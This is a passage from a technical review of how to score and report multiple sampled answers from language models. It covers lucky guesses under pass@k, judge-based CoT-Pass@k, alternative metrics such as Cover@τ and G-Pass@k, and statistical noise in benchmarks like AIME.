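Fewer of stronger models' correct answers seem to be lucky guesses, at least on easier problems. Yona and colleagues cite an earlier check of 105 correct answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, in which more than 90% of the reasoning traces were valid.

Guessing could inflate the base models' scores at large k, so Yue and colleagues read traces for the problems a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, where luck was most likely to matter. The table shows how many of these problems had at least one correct answer with a valid trace.

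| Benchmark | Starting model | RLVR model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Visual mathematics | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

For AIME, they first removed problems that seemed easy to guess. They had the 7B base model answer each problem many times without reasoning, and dropped a problem if the model sometimes got it right, but less than 5% of the time. This removed 12 of the 30 problems, and the pass@k curves for the other 18 followed much the same pattern as before. The base model solved seven of the remaining problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The table omits one of these seven because its trace skipped too many steps to judge.

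These checks are good evidence that the base models can sometimes reach hard answers by valid reasoning, but weak evidence about how often they do. The 95% confidence interval for the true share is 36% to nearly 100% with five successes in six, and 22% to 96% with four. Researchers would need roughly 100 problems per model to distinguish a true share of five sixths from one of two thirds, and each year's AIME has only 30.

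The GSM8K result is more precise, with a range of 80% to nearly 100% for the base model. But success on school word problems may be weak evidence about competition mathematics. A problem also counts as solved if just one trace is valid, so none of these figures measure what share of the correct answers were lucky.

It can also be hard to decide whether a trace is valid. One trace that Yue and colleagues present as correct solves an AIME problem about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of the listed items. In its final calculation, the model adds numbers that total 2,024 but gets 1,924, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. Both numbers are 100 too small, so the errors cancel and the model gets the right answer, 73. One reader might accept this as a valid method with two slips, while a stricter reader might call it luck.

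### Using a judge model

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that lucky answers inflate base models' pass@k scores at large k. One of their examples is an AIME 2024 problem about rhombuses with corners on a hyperbola. The base model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square and put its centre in the wrong place, but still got the right answer, 480.

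A proposed metric, CoT-Pass@k, counts a sample only if its answer is correct and a judge model approves its reasoning trace. The formula is otherwise the same as for pass@k. If a model answers a problem correctly three times in 256 samples and the judge rejects all three traces, pass@256 is 1 and CoT-Pass@256 is 0.

The judge is an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a version of DeepSeek-R1. It assesses each trace three times, and Wen and colleagues report results for three rules: at least one approval, a majority, or all three. If the judge approved 20% of flawed traces and its mistakes were independent, it would approve only 0.8% of them all three times. But its mistakes may not be independent, because a judge that overlooks an error once may overlook it again for the same reason.

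#### Where a gap appears

Wen and colleagues compared DAPO-32B, an RLVR model, with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with DAPO-32B or overtook it. On CoT-Pass@k, DAPO-32B stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorised its solutions.

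Other mathematics benchmarks showed no clear gap at large k:

- On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, the base model also produced approved solutions when it had enough attempts.
- On Minerva, RLVR brought no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch with the training data, since Minerva has many physics problems and free-form answers, while DAPO-32B trained on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.
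- When the starting model was an R1-distilled 7B model, further RLVR produced no clear gap on either AIME.

The base model's results fit the guessing explanation, because AIME combines hard problems with answers that are easy to guess. But they also mean the main finding depends on 60 problems and one pair of models.

#### How RLVR could reduce guessing

RLVR can make valid reasoning more common even though it gives lucky answers the same reward. Suppose 20% of a model's traces are valid, and that valid traces reach the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 10% of the time. The average reward is

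0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

On average, a valid trace earns 0.64 more than the mean reward and a flawed one earns 0.16 less, so training makes valid traces more likely. Wen and colleagues prove that this holds in GRPO when valid traces reach the right answer more often than flawed ones and the groups of samples are large. The argument fails if a common mistake leads to the right answer more reliably than valid reasoning does.

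Training did not eliminate flawed traces. When Wen and colleagues repeated DAPO's training, the model eventually answered most of the training problems correctly almost every time. But on a typical one of these problems, the judge still rejected about 30% of the traces that led to correct answers.

They also tested the quality of the traces without the judge, by fine-tuning the base model on traces from different stages of RLVR. Traces from later stages produced more accurate models, and those from DAPO-32B brought the base model's pass@1 up to about DAPO-32B's level. This is good evidence that RLVR improved the traces in some useful way. However, traces in which the judge had found errors also became better training material at later stages, so the improvement can't just be a drop in errors the judge can detect.

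### Guessing is harder in code

A program is very unlikely to pass a thorough set of tests by luck, so pass@k is a better measure of ability for code than for short numerical answers. Wen and colleagues used six versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, to compare AceReason-Nemotron-7B, an RLVR model, with the R1-distilled model it was trained from. The RLVR model had clearly higher pass@k on most versions, with k up to 1,024. A second RLVR model, Skywork-OR1-7B, also kept its lead over the same starting model on the latest version. At large k, all of that lead came from medium and hard problems.

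Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern on LiveCodeBench and two other coding benchmarks, where the starting models overtook their RLVR versions. Guessing can't plausibly explain that crossover. Both findings could be correct, because the RLVR models were trained differently and LiveCodeBench changes between versions. Neither group's coding experiments started from a true base model.

### Do the judges notice bad reasoning?

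CoT-Pass@k is useful only if the judge can tell valid reasoning from flawed reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this by deliberately damaging good solutions. They took 720 correct solutions by two Qwen3.5 models to mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. A program then made four damaged copies of each:

- One copy had a single number changed near the middle of the trace.
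- One had the last quarter of the trace deleted and the correct answer put back at the end.
- One had only the final answer changed.
- One had the answer changed everywhere it appeared, so the trace seemed to support the wrong answer.

Three judge models assessed every version three times, using Wen and colleagues' instructions plus a short note about language for the Turkish and Portuguese problems. The table shows how often a majority of the verdicts were approvals. The original judge is the one Wen and colleagues chose.

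| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 92.9% | 97.8% | 90.1% |
| One number changed | 93.1% | 98.2% | 91.9% |
| Last quarter deleted | 85.1% | 92.1% | 86.7% |
| Final answer changed | 18.1% | 34.3% | 70.6% |
| Answer changed throughout | 24.6% | 54.2% | 61.8% |

In normal use, the judge sees only solutions with correct answers, so only the first three rows apply directly to CoT-Pass@k. Changing a number had no detectable effect on any judge's approval rate, and deleting a quarter of the trace lowered it by at most eight points.

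The last two rows show that the two larger judges usually rejected a wrong final answer, but approved it more often when the trace contained the same wrong number throughout. That version has more errors, so a judge that checked the mathematics should have approved it less often. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that these two judges mostly check whether the trace and the answer agree. The original judge approved most of the wrong answers in both versions. It also contradicted itself on 22% of the undamaged solutions for which it gave three verdicts.

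Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether each changed number mattered. Some may be in lines that later steps never use, and a judge might reasonably dismiss such an error as a slip. The nonsensical reasoning in the Pythia trace is also much worse than one altered number in an otherwise good solution. The audit is therefore good evidence that a judge's approval doesn't show that a trace is sound, but weaker evidence that judges can't detect an outright guess.

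It is unclear how this affects the AIME gap that Wen and colleagues found. If the judge approved many lucky answers and the base model produced more of them, the true gap would be larger than the measured one. If the judge was biased toward orderly, fluent writing, it could have rejected valid but clumsy traces from the base model, and the true gap would be smaller.

### The judge changes little for newer models

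Taşaltı and colleagues also measured the share of problems for which a model gave a correct answer but no approved trace, which is the difference between pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64. On AIME 2026 in three languages and a Turkish mathematics olympiad, the difference averaged 19.7 percentage points for four Qwen2.5 models and 4.1 points for six newer models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. With a single attempt, the differences were only 2.7 and 2.0 points, so the large difference for the older models came from repeated sampling, as expected from the example with the hard problem.

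The difference was smaller in newer models for two reasons. The main judge, Qwen3.6, approved 94.8% of their correct solutions, compared with 61.6% for the older models. The newer models also typically solved a problem dozens of times in 64 attempts, and a single approval was enough for the problem to count.

The newer models' higher approval rate isn't explained entirely by their larger number of correct answers. Even on problems that a model solved only once or twice, the judge approved 66% of the newer models' correct solutions and 23% of the older models'. Newer models may guess less, or they may write more convincingly when they guess. It's hard to tell which, because the judges failed to notice the planted errors.

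These results also suggest that base models don't always guess more than other models. The difference was 15.6 points for the Qwen2.5-7B base model and 22.1 points for its instruction-tuned version. It was zero for the Qwen3.5 9B base model, but that model writes long reasoning by default, so its training data may have included many reasoning traces.

The newer models had at most 9 billion parameters, and the study did not test the leading commercial models.

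#### Token limits

The limit on output length affected pass@64 much more than the judge did. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, turning thinking on in two Qwen3.5 models lowered their average pass@64 on the English AIME problems from 91.7% to 40.0%, because 87% of the outputs reached the limit, usually before giving an answer. When Taşaltı and colleagues raised the limit to 65,536 tokens, pass@64 rose to 96.7%. CoT-Pass@64 equalled pass@64 at both limits.

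A judge can also run out of tokens. An unfinished verdict can't count as an approval, so it can make good reasoning look bad. Gemma 4 failed to finish between 33% and 54% of its judgments of the Qwen3.5 models' solutions with thinking on. Across four newer models with thinking on, the average difference between pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 was 5.7 points with Gemma 4 as the judge and 1.4 points with Qwen3.6 judging the same solutions. Counting the unfinished judgments as approvals would remove 93% of the difference found with Gemma 4. This is an upper limit, because some of those judgments would have been rejections.

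### What remains of each side's case

Lucky answers probably inflate the base model's scores on AIME, as Wen and colleagues argue. But their estimate of the effect depends on a judge whose approval is weak evidence that the reasoning is correct, so CoT-Pass@k can't establish that DAPO-32B solves AIME problems that its base model can't. Wen and colleagues' coding results are better evidence that RLVR can extend what a model solves, because they don't depend on a judge.

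Of the evidence from Yue and colleagues, the coding crossover is the least affected by guessing. Their claim that the base model can already solve what the RLVR model solves is less secure on AIME 2024, where some of the base model's correct answers may have been lucky guesses. They checked only the hardest few problems by hand and did not confirm a valid trace for every one.

Some of the problems that Chen, Zheng and colleagues counted as lost during RLVR could have been solved by guessing before training, even those with several correct answers. A flawed method that reaches the right answer 2% of the time would produce about five correct answers in 256 attempts. If training eliminated such a method, pass@256 would fall even though the model had lost no ability to solve the problem properly.

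## How should a set of sampled answers be read and reported?

The most informative report lists how often the model gave each answer to each question, and which answer is correct. Readers can compute every common score from this list, but no single score contains all the information in it. Agreement between samples shows that a model is consistent, but it is evidence that an answer is right only if the model's consistent answers have usually been right on similar questions.

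### One set of samples, several scores

Suppose a model answers four questions 20 times each, with these results:

| Question | Samples | Share giving the most common answer | Answer entropy | Accuracy | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 right | 100% | 0 | 1.00 | right |
| B | 20 with the same wrong answer | 100% | 0 | 0 | wrong |
| C | 10 right, 10 different wrong answers | 50% | 1.84 | 0.50 | right |
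| D | 1 right, 19 different wrong answers | 5% | 3.00 | 0.05 | tie |

Pass@20 is 0.75, because three of the four questions have at least one correct sample. Mean accuracy is 0.39. Majority vote scores 0.5 if the 20-way tie on question D counts as a failure.

Mean accuracy estimates how often someone who asks once will get a correct answer. For someone who asks 20 times, majority-vote accuracy applies if they have no way to check the answers, and pass@20 applies if they have a perfect checker.

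Pass@20 also depends heavily on a single sample. If the one correct answer to question D had been wrong, pass@20 would have dropped from 0.75 to 0.50, but mean accuracy only from 0.39 to 0.38.

### When agreement is evidence of correctness

If a model gives the same answer in all twenty samples, we can be 95% confident that it gives that answer at least 86% of the time, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so the result is the same for question A, where the model is always right, and question B, where it is always wrong.

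To judge whether an answer is right, it helps to know how often the model's consistent answers have been right before. In the repetition trials by Pinhanez and colleagues, this rate works out to about 81% for the Llama-3-8B base model and about 72% for the instruction-tuned version at a temperature of 0.3.

Instruction tuning made the model more accurate and more consistent, but it also made consistency weaker evidence of correctness. Agreement was still informative, since answers that agreed were correct more often than the tuned model's overall rate of 64.5%. Any training that increases consistency faster than accuracy could have the same effect.

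Semantic entropy extends the idea of agreement to free text. It groups samples that mean the same thing and computes the entropy over the groups, so "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as one answer. It can flag questions C and D, where the model's answers vary, but not question B, which would have a semantic entropy of zero.

#### A majority vote levels off

With more samples, a majority vote settles on the model's most likely answer, so accuracy levels off at the share of questions where that answer is correct. Asking question B another thousand times would almost certainly not help.

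Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report such a plateau in *ExpThink*. They drew 512 samples per AIME 2024 problem from the R1-distilled Qwen-1.5B model, and its majority-vote accuracy stayed at about 33.3% (10 of 30 problems) from 16 samples onward. A version they trained to reason more briefly kept improving and reached 50.0% with 512 samples.

The paper attributes the improvement to more varied reasoning because trace length varied more from run to run in the trained model than in the original (a standard deviation of 66% of the mean length, compared with 29%). This is weak evidence that the answers varied more, since traces of different lengths can reach the same answer.

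Unfinished traces may explain the plateau better. Bian and colleagues limited outputs to 16,384 tokens, and the original model's traces averaged 12,300, so many probably reached the limit. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek*, a vendor's page for the same model, lists 52.7% for a vote of 64 samples. Single-sample accuracy is nearly the same in the two sources, at 27.9% and 28.9%, so a generally weaker model can't explain the 19-point gap between their voting results.

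How the vote treats unfinished outputs could explain it. Suppose half of the outputs for a problem never reach an answer, 30% give the right answer, and four wrong answers get 5% each. The right answer wins if the vote ignores unfinished outputs, but loses to "no answer" if the vote counts them. Bian and colleagues don't describe how they handled this, so the explanation is only a possibility.

### Confidence after reasoning

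Using a model's confidence in a single answer takes less compute than sampling the question 20 times. But reasoning can make that confidence a much worse guide to correctness, though the effect differs between models.

In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) tested this with 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. He measured the entropy of the answer tokens and calculated AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong "yes" has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right "yes". A score of 0.5 means that entropy is no better than chance at finding errors.

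| Model | Wrong "yes" answers | AUROC of answer entropy | AUROC of trace entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 51 | 0.899 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 34 | 0.492 | 0.647 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 35 | 0.716 | 0.759 |

Answer entropy predicted errors well in the Qwen model that answered directly, but no better than chance in the Qwen model that reasoned first. In the GLM model, it still predicted errors fairly well after reasoning. With about 35 errors per model, each figure could be off by roughly 0.1, but the difference between 0.492 and 0.716 is probably real.

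Singal attributes the collapse in the Qwen model to the thinking itself, but the two Qwen versions also had different training, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of thinking from that of training. The collapse also seems to depend on the questions. On HallusionBench, a harder set of questions about images, the same thinking model's answer entropy had an AUROC of 0.662.

Singal used greedy decoding and one trace per question, so answer entropy measures certainty within a trace, not variation between traces. The result is good evidence against relying on answer-token probabilities after reasoning, but it doesn't show that agreement between separately sampled traces is also useless.

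Asking the model how confident it is has similar problems. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, asked four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, to state a confidence with each answer. Their stated confidence was often above 85% even when they were wrong. More reasoning made them more overconfident, especially on questions they got wrong.

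Mei and colleagues then gave the trace to a model again and asked it to look for flaws. In one example, a model had guessed with 75% confidence that an art commission dated from 1961, when the correct year was 1969. It lowered its confidence to 20% after identifying that the trace relied on vague biographical guesses. This second step improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

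These models are now old, and newer ones may be better calibrated. The general precaution is to test a confidence signal on questions with known answers before relying on it, and to repeat the test when the model changes.

### Scores that keep more of the distribution

Several newer scores show how often a model solves each problem, not just whether it ever does. They still count all wrong answers the same, so they can't distinguish the repeated mistake on question B from 20 different mistakes.

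#### Cover@τ

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. In the four-question example, the observed success rates are 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.05. Cover@τ is therefore 0.75 for τ up to 0.05, 0.50 for τ above 0.05 and up to 0.5, and 0.25 for higher τ.

Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ. For a problem with success rate p, the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)^k, starts at zero when p is zero. Its slope at τ is k(1 − τ)^(k−1), so adding up the slope from 0 to p gives the chance of success. Each threshold τ adds to the total only if p is at least τ, which is also the condition for counting the problem in Cover@τ. Averaging over problems gives

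pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ

with τ running from 0 to 1. The weights add up to 1 and form a Beta(1, k) distribution. When k = 1, every threshold has the same weight, so the area under the Cover@τ curve is the mean accuracy. In the example this is 0.05 × 0.75 + 0.45 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.39.

When k = 20, about 64% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.05 and about a millionth falls above 0.5. Pass@20 therefore barely distinguishes a problem the model solves half the time from one it always solves. With these weights, the example has a pass@20 of 0.66. The earlier figure of 0.75 is higher because it counts question D as solved, but a model with a true success rate of 5% on that question would fail all 20 attempts in 36% of new sets.

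Dragoi and colleagues used the measure on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and several versions of it trained with RLVR. The table shows averages over five types of mathematics problem from OMEGA, a benchmark of generated problems. The test problems differed from those used in training.

| Training | Mean accuracy | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (instruction-tuned model) | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
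| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| GSPO | 18.0% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

The GRPO and GSPO models have almost the same mean accuracy, but the GRPO model solves more problems at least occasionally and the GSPO model solves more problems reliably. The instruction-tuned model solves almost no problems reliably.

On one type of probability problem, the instruction-tuned model solved every problem within 8,192 attempts, but the test set contained only 30 different answers. On a harder version, it clearly beat the RLVR models with many attempts, but its Cover@τ dropped sharply between thresholds of 0.01 and 0.025. Dragoi and colleagues see the drop as a sign of guessing, but a valid method that the model rarely finds would produce the same drop, so Cover@τ can't distinguish the two.

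The threshold also has to exceed the success rate of guessing. On a four-option test, a model that picks at random has a success rate of 25% on every question, so its Cover@0.2 would be 100%.

#### G-Pass@k and the all-k-correct score

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, take a similar approach but keep a fixed number of attempts. Their G-Pass@k with threshold τ is the chance that at least τk of k samples are correct, rounded up to a whole number. If c of n samples for a question are correct, the estimate is

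Σ C(c, j) × C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k)

where j runs from that minimum number up to k. Each term is the share of k-sample subsets with exactly j correct answers. Suppose k is 4 in the four-question example. The score is 0.54 if one correct sample is enough, 0.43 if two are needed, 0.32 if three are needed and 0.26 if all four must be correct.

The lowest threshold gives ordinary pass@k. The highest gives the all-k-correct score, C(c, k) / C(n, k), which suits a system that has to work every time. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls this score Pass-hat@k and notes that some papers call it G-Pass@k, so a report should define whichever score it uses.

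Liu and colleagues drew 48 samples per question on LiveMathBench, a collection of competition and exam problems, and computed the scores for k = 16:

| Model | Greedy decoding | At least 8 of 16 correct | At least 12 of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.1% | 83.6% | 79.1% | 69.5% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 72.7% | 74.9% | 65.8% | 40.1% |
| R1-distilled Qwen-32B | 67.7% | 81.2% | 72.3% | 54.5% |
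| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 51.7% | 47.3% | 39.6% | 29.0% |
| Mistral-Large-Instruct | 41.6% | 39.4% | 37.1% | 32.9% |

The models' ranking depends on the threshold. QwQ beat the R1-distilled model by 5 points with greedy decoding but was 14 points behind when all 16 samples had to be correct. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct led Mistral-Large by 10 points on the first measure and trailed it by 4 on the second.

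Some of the decline that Liu and colleagues interpret as instability is inevitable, because requiring more correct samples can only lower the score. A model that solved every problem 95% of the time would get all 16 samples right on only 44% of problems. Liu and colleagues also report that models of every kind did worse than with greedy decoding even when only half of the samples had to be correct, but in their results five of the six reasoning models did better.

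#### Bayesian estimates

If a model fails a question in all 20 attempts, a score based on the observed success rate puts its success rate at zero. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates a range of plausible success rates for each question. The method starts with a prior, which describes what rates are plausible before any samples, and updates it with the results.

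If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first, and the model gets c of N samples right, the new distribution is Beta(c + 1, N − c + 1). Its mean and variance are

mean μ = (c + 1) / (N + 2)

variance = μ(1 − μ) / (N + 3)

For question B, with no correct answers in 20, the estimated success rate is 1/22, or 4.5%, and there is a 5% chance that the true rate exceeds 13%. Across all four questions, the estimated accuracy is 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

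With the same number of samples per question, averaging these means gives (N × accuracy + 1) / (N + 2). This increases with accuracy, so it ranks models in the same order as mean accuracy. The method's contribution is its uncertainty estimate. With few samples, the estimated accuracy can be misleading on hard tests, because a model that is sampled twice per question and fails every time would get 25%. Hariri and colleagues suggest using results from a related model as the prior, but in their simulations too much old data made later rankings worse.

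They also tested how many trials each method needed before its ranking of 11 models matched the ranking after 80 trials. On problems from HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, the Bayesian estimate needed about 44 trials on average, and the best version of pass@k needed about 70. But the 80-trial ranking was based on mean accuracy, and the Bayesian estimate always ranks models in the same order as mean accuracy. This gave it a built-in advantage, so the result doesn't show that pass@k is worse at measuring what it is meant to measure.

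The simulations are better evidence of how many samples a close comparison needs. For two simulated models with accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions, 80 samples per question gave the right order 83.7% of the time. Reaching about 95% took 199.

### How much a score would change

Error bars on a benchmark score have to allow for both prediction variance and data variance. Let p be the model's success rate on a question, which varies from question to question, and let K be the number of independent samples per question. For a given question, the average of K samples has a variance of p(1 − p)/K. Choosing questions at random adds the variance of p itself. For a test with n questions, the variance of the mean score is therefore

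(Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] / K) / n

where E means the average over questions. Taking more samples shrinks only the second term. The table shows what this means for a 30-question test on which a model always solves a third of the questions, solves a third of them half the time, and never solves the rest. The figures are standard errors in percentage points.

| Samples per question | Same 30 questions again | 30 new questions of the same kind |
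|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 7.5 |

Asking 300 questions once each takes as many samples as asking 30 questions ten times each, but it gives a standard error of only 2.9 points when estimating performance on new questions. Repeated sampling helps describe how a model behaves on particular questions, but adding questions does more to improve an estimate of its general ability.

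The overall standard error can be estimated as the standard deviation of the per-question averages divided by √n. In the four-question example it is 0.23, while the standard error from drawing new samples on the same four questions is only 0.03. The intervals reported by Hariri and colleagues cover only the uncertainty from drawing new samples.

When two models answer the same questions, the best way to compare them is to compute the difference in their accuracy on each question, then the standard error of the mean difference. This removes the variation in question difficulty that affects both models equally. If one model's success rate is 5 points higher on every question, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty to the gap, even if each model's own score is very uncertain.

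Hariri and colleagues recommend not declaring a winner when two intervals overlap, which is stricter than necessary. If two independent scores each have a standard error of 1 point, their 95% intervals overlap until the scores differ by 3.9 points, but a difference of 2.8 is already significant at the 5% level. Their other rule, which compares the difference with its own standard error, avoids this problem.

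#### Repeated runs on AIME 2024

Real scores on small tests vary about as much as the formula suggests. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) lists repeated runs of the R1-distilled Qwen-32B model on AIME 2024. The first 21 scores ranged from 60.0% to 80.0%, and 43% of all pairs of those runs differed by at least 10 points. A reported improvement of that size could therefore come from two runs of the same model. The average over 64 runs was 71.8%.

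Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested many small reasoning models in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, using ten random seeds for AIME. Their text reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds, but their main results show at most 8.9 on AIME 2024, and the score on 30 independent questions can't have a true standard deviation above 9.1 points. The larger figures may describe the gap between the best and worst runs.

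Several published improvements were no larger than this noise. The R1-distilled Qwen-1.5B model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, and Open-RS2, a version with further RLVR training, averaged 31.3%, a gap of 2.6 points with a standard error of about 2.9. DeepScaleR, another version, averaged 37.0%. Its lead of 8.3 points over the original model, with a standard error of about 2.6, is good evidence of a real improvement on these 30 problems.

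Hochlehnert and colleagues also report that RLVR caused no consistent loss of diversity, because pass@5 and pass@10 mostly rose. These gains are weak evidence against the crossovers at larger k. DeepScaleR's lead over its starting model on AIME 2024 shrank from 9.0 points at k = 1 to 0.2 at k = 10, as it would shortly before the curves crossed.

#### Noise that more samples do not remove

The formula assumes that samples are independent, but sometimes many answers in a run get better or worse together. In the same tests, one 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 12.0% on MATH500, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points over three runs. If the 500 questions were independent, the standard deviation should have been at most about 1.5 points. Something must have affected many questions at once, such as a change in how often the model followed the answer format.

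Hardware and software can also change a model's score. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on AIME 2024, even after averaging over seeds. Switching between two evaluation programs left one model's score at 26.6% and changed another's from 22.2% to 17.7%. This comparison used only three seeds, so the difference could be chance.

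Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical results. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, ran ten prompting and search strategies 30 times each on six tasks. For the strategies they retested at different temperatures, scores varied about as much at a temperature of 0 as at 0.7. The researchers suggest that the causes include how providers group requests and randomness within the strategies.

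On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, the best strategy beat the second-best in 77% of head-to-head runs. A single run of each would rank them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, averaging five runs of each strategy would put the better one ahead about 95% of the time.

Potatmitis and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort of three models and found no reliable change in quality or in variation between runs. They had only ten runs per setting, too few to detect a modest change in variation. The result still adds to the evidence that higher effort doesn't reliably make scores steadier.

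### What a report should state

Missing details can make two scores impossible to compare. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the settings that developers used to evaluate 21 open reasoning models on AIME 2024. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, output limits from about 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and the number of samples from 1 to 64. A useful report should include the following:

- **Samples.** State the number of questions, the number of samples per question and how many separate runs produced them. For a test as small as AIME, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs. Pass@k needs more than k samples per question, or a single lucky answer can decide whether a question counts as solved.
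- **Temperature and other settings.** Give the temperature, top-p, prompt, reasoning effort, model version, hardware and software. In the tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, changing the temperature alone moved some models' accuracy by up to 15 points. They recommend choosing the best temperature for each model. For comparing answer spread, it is also worth showing results at a shared temperature, since tuning it separately could create or hide a difference.
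- **Token limit and unfinished outputs.** State the limit, how many outputs reached it, how many gave no usable answer and how each score treats them. In the study by Singal, the thinking version of Qwen gave no clear answer to 22% of the questions about photographs. Its accuracy was 71.0% if those counted as wrong and 91.1% if they were left out.
- **Answer counts.** For each question, list every distinct answer, how many samples gave it and whether it is correct. Explain how the evaluation matched equivalent answers. Publishing the traces as well lets others check the reasoning behind rare correct answers.
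- **A guessing baseline.** Show what a method that can't reason would score with the same number of attempts.
- **Intervals.** Say whether an interval covers new samples on the same questions, new questions, or both. For a comparison between two models, give an interval for the difference.
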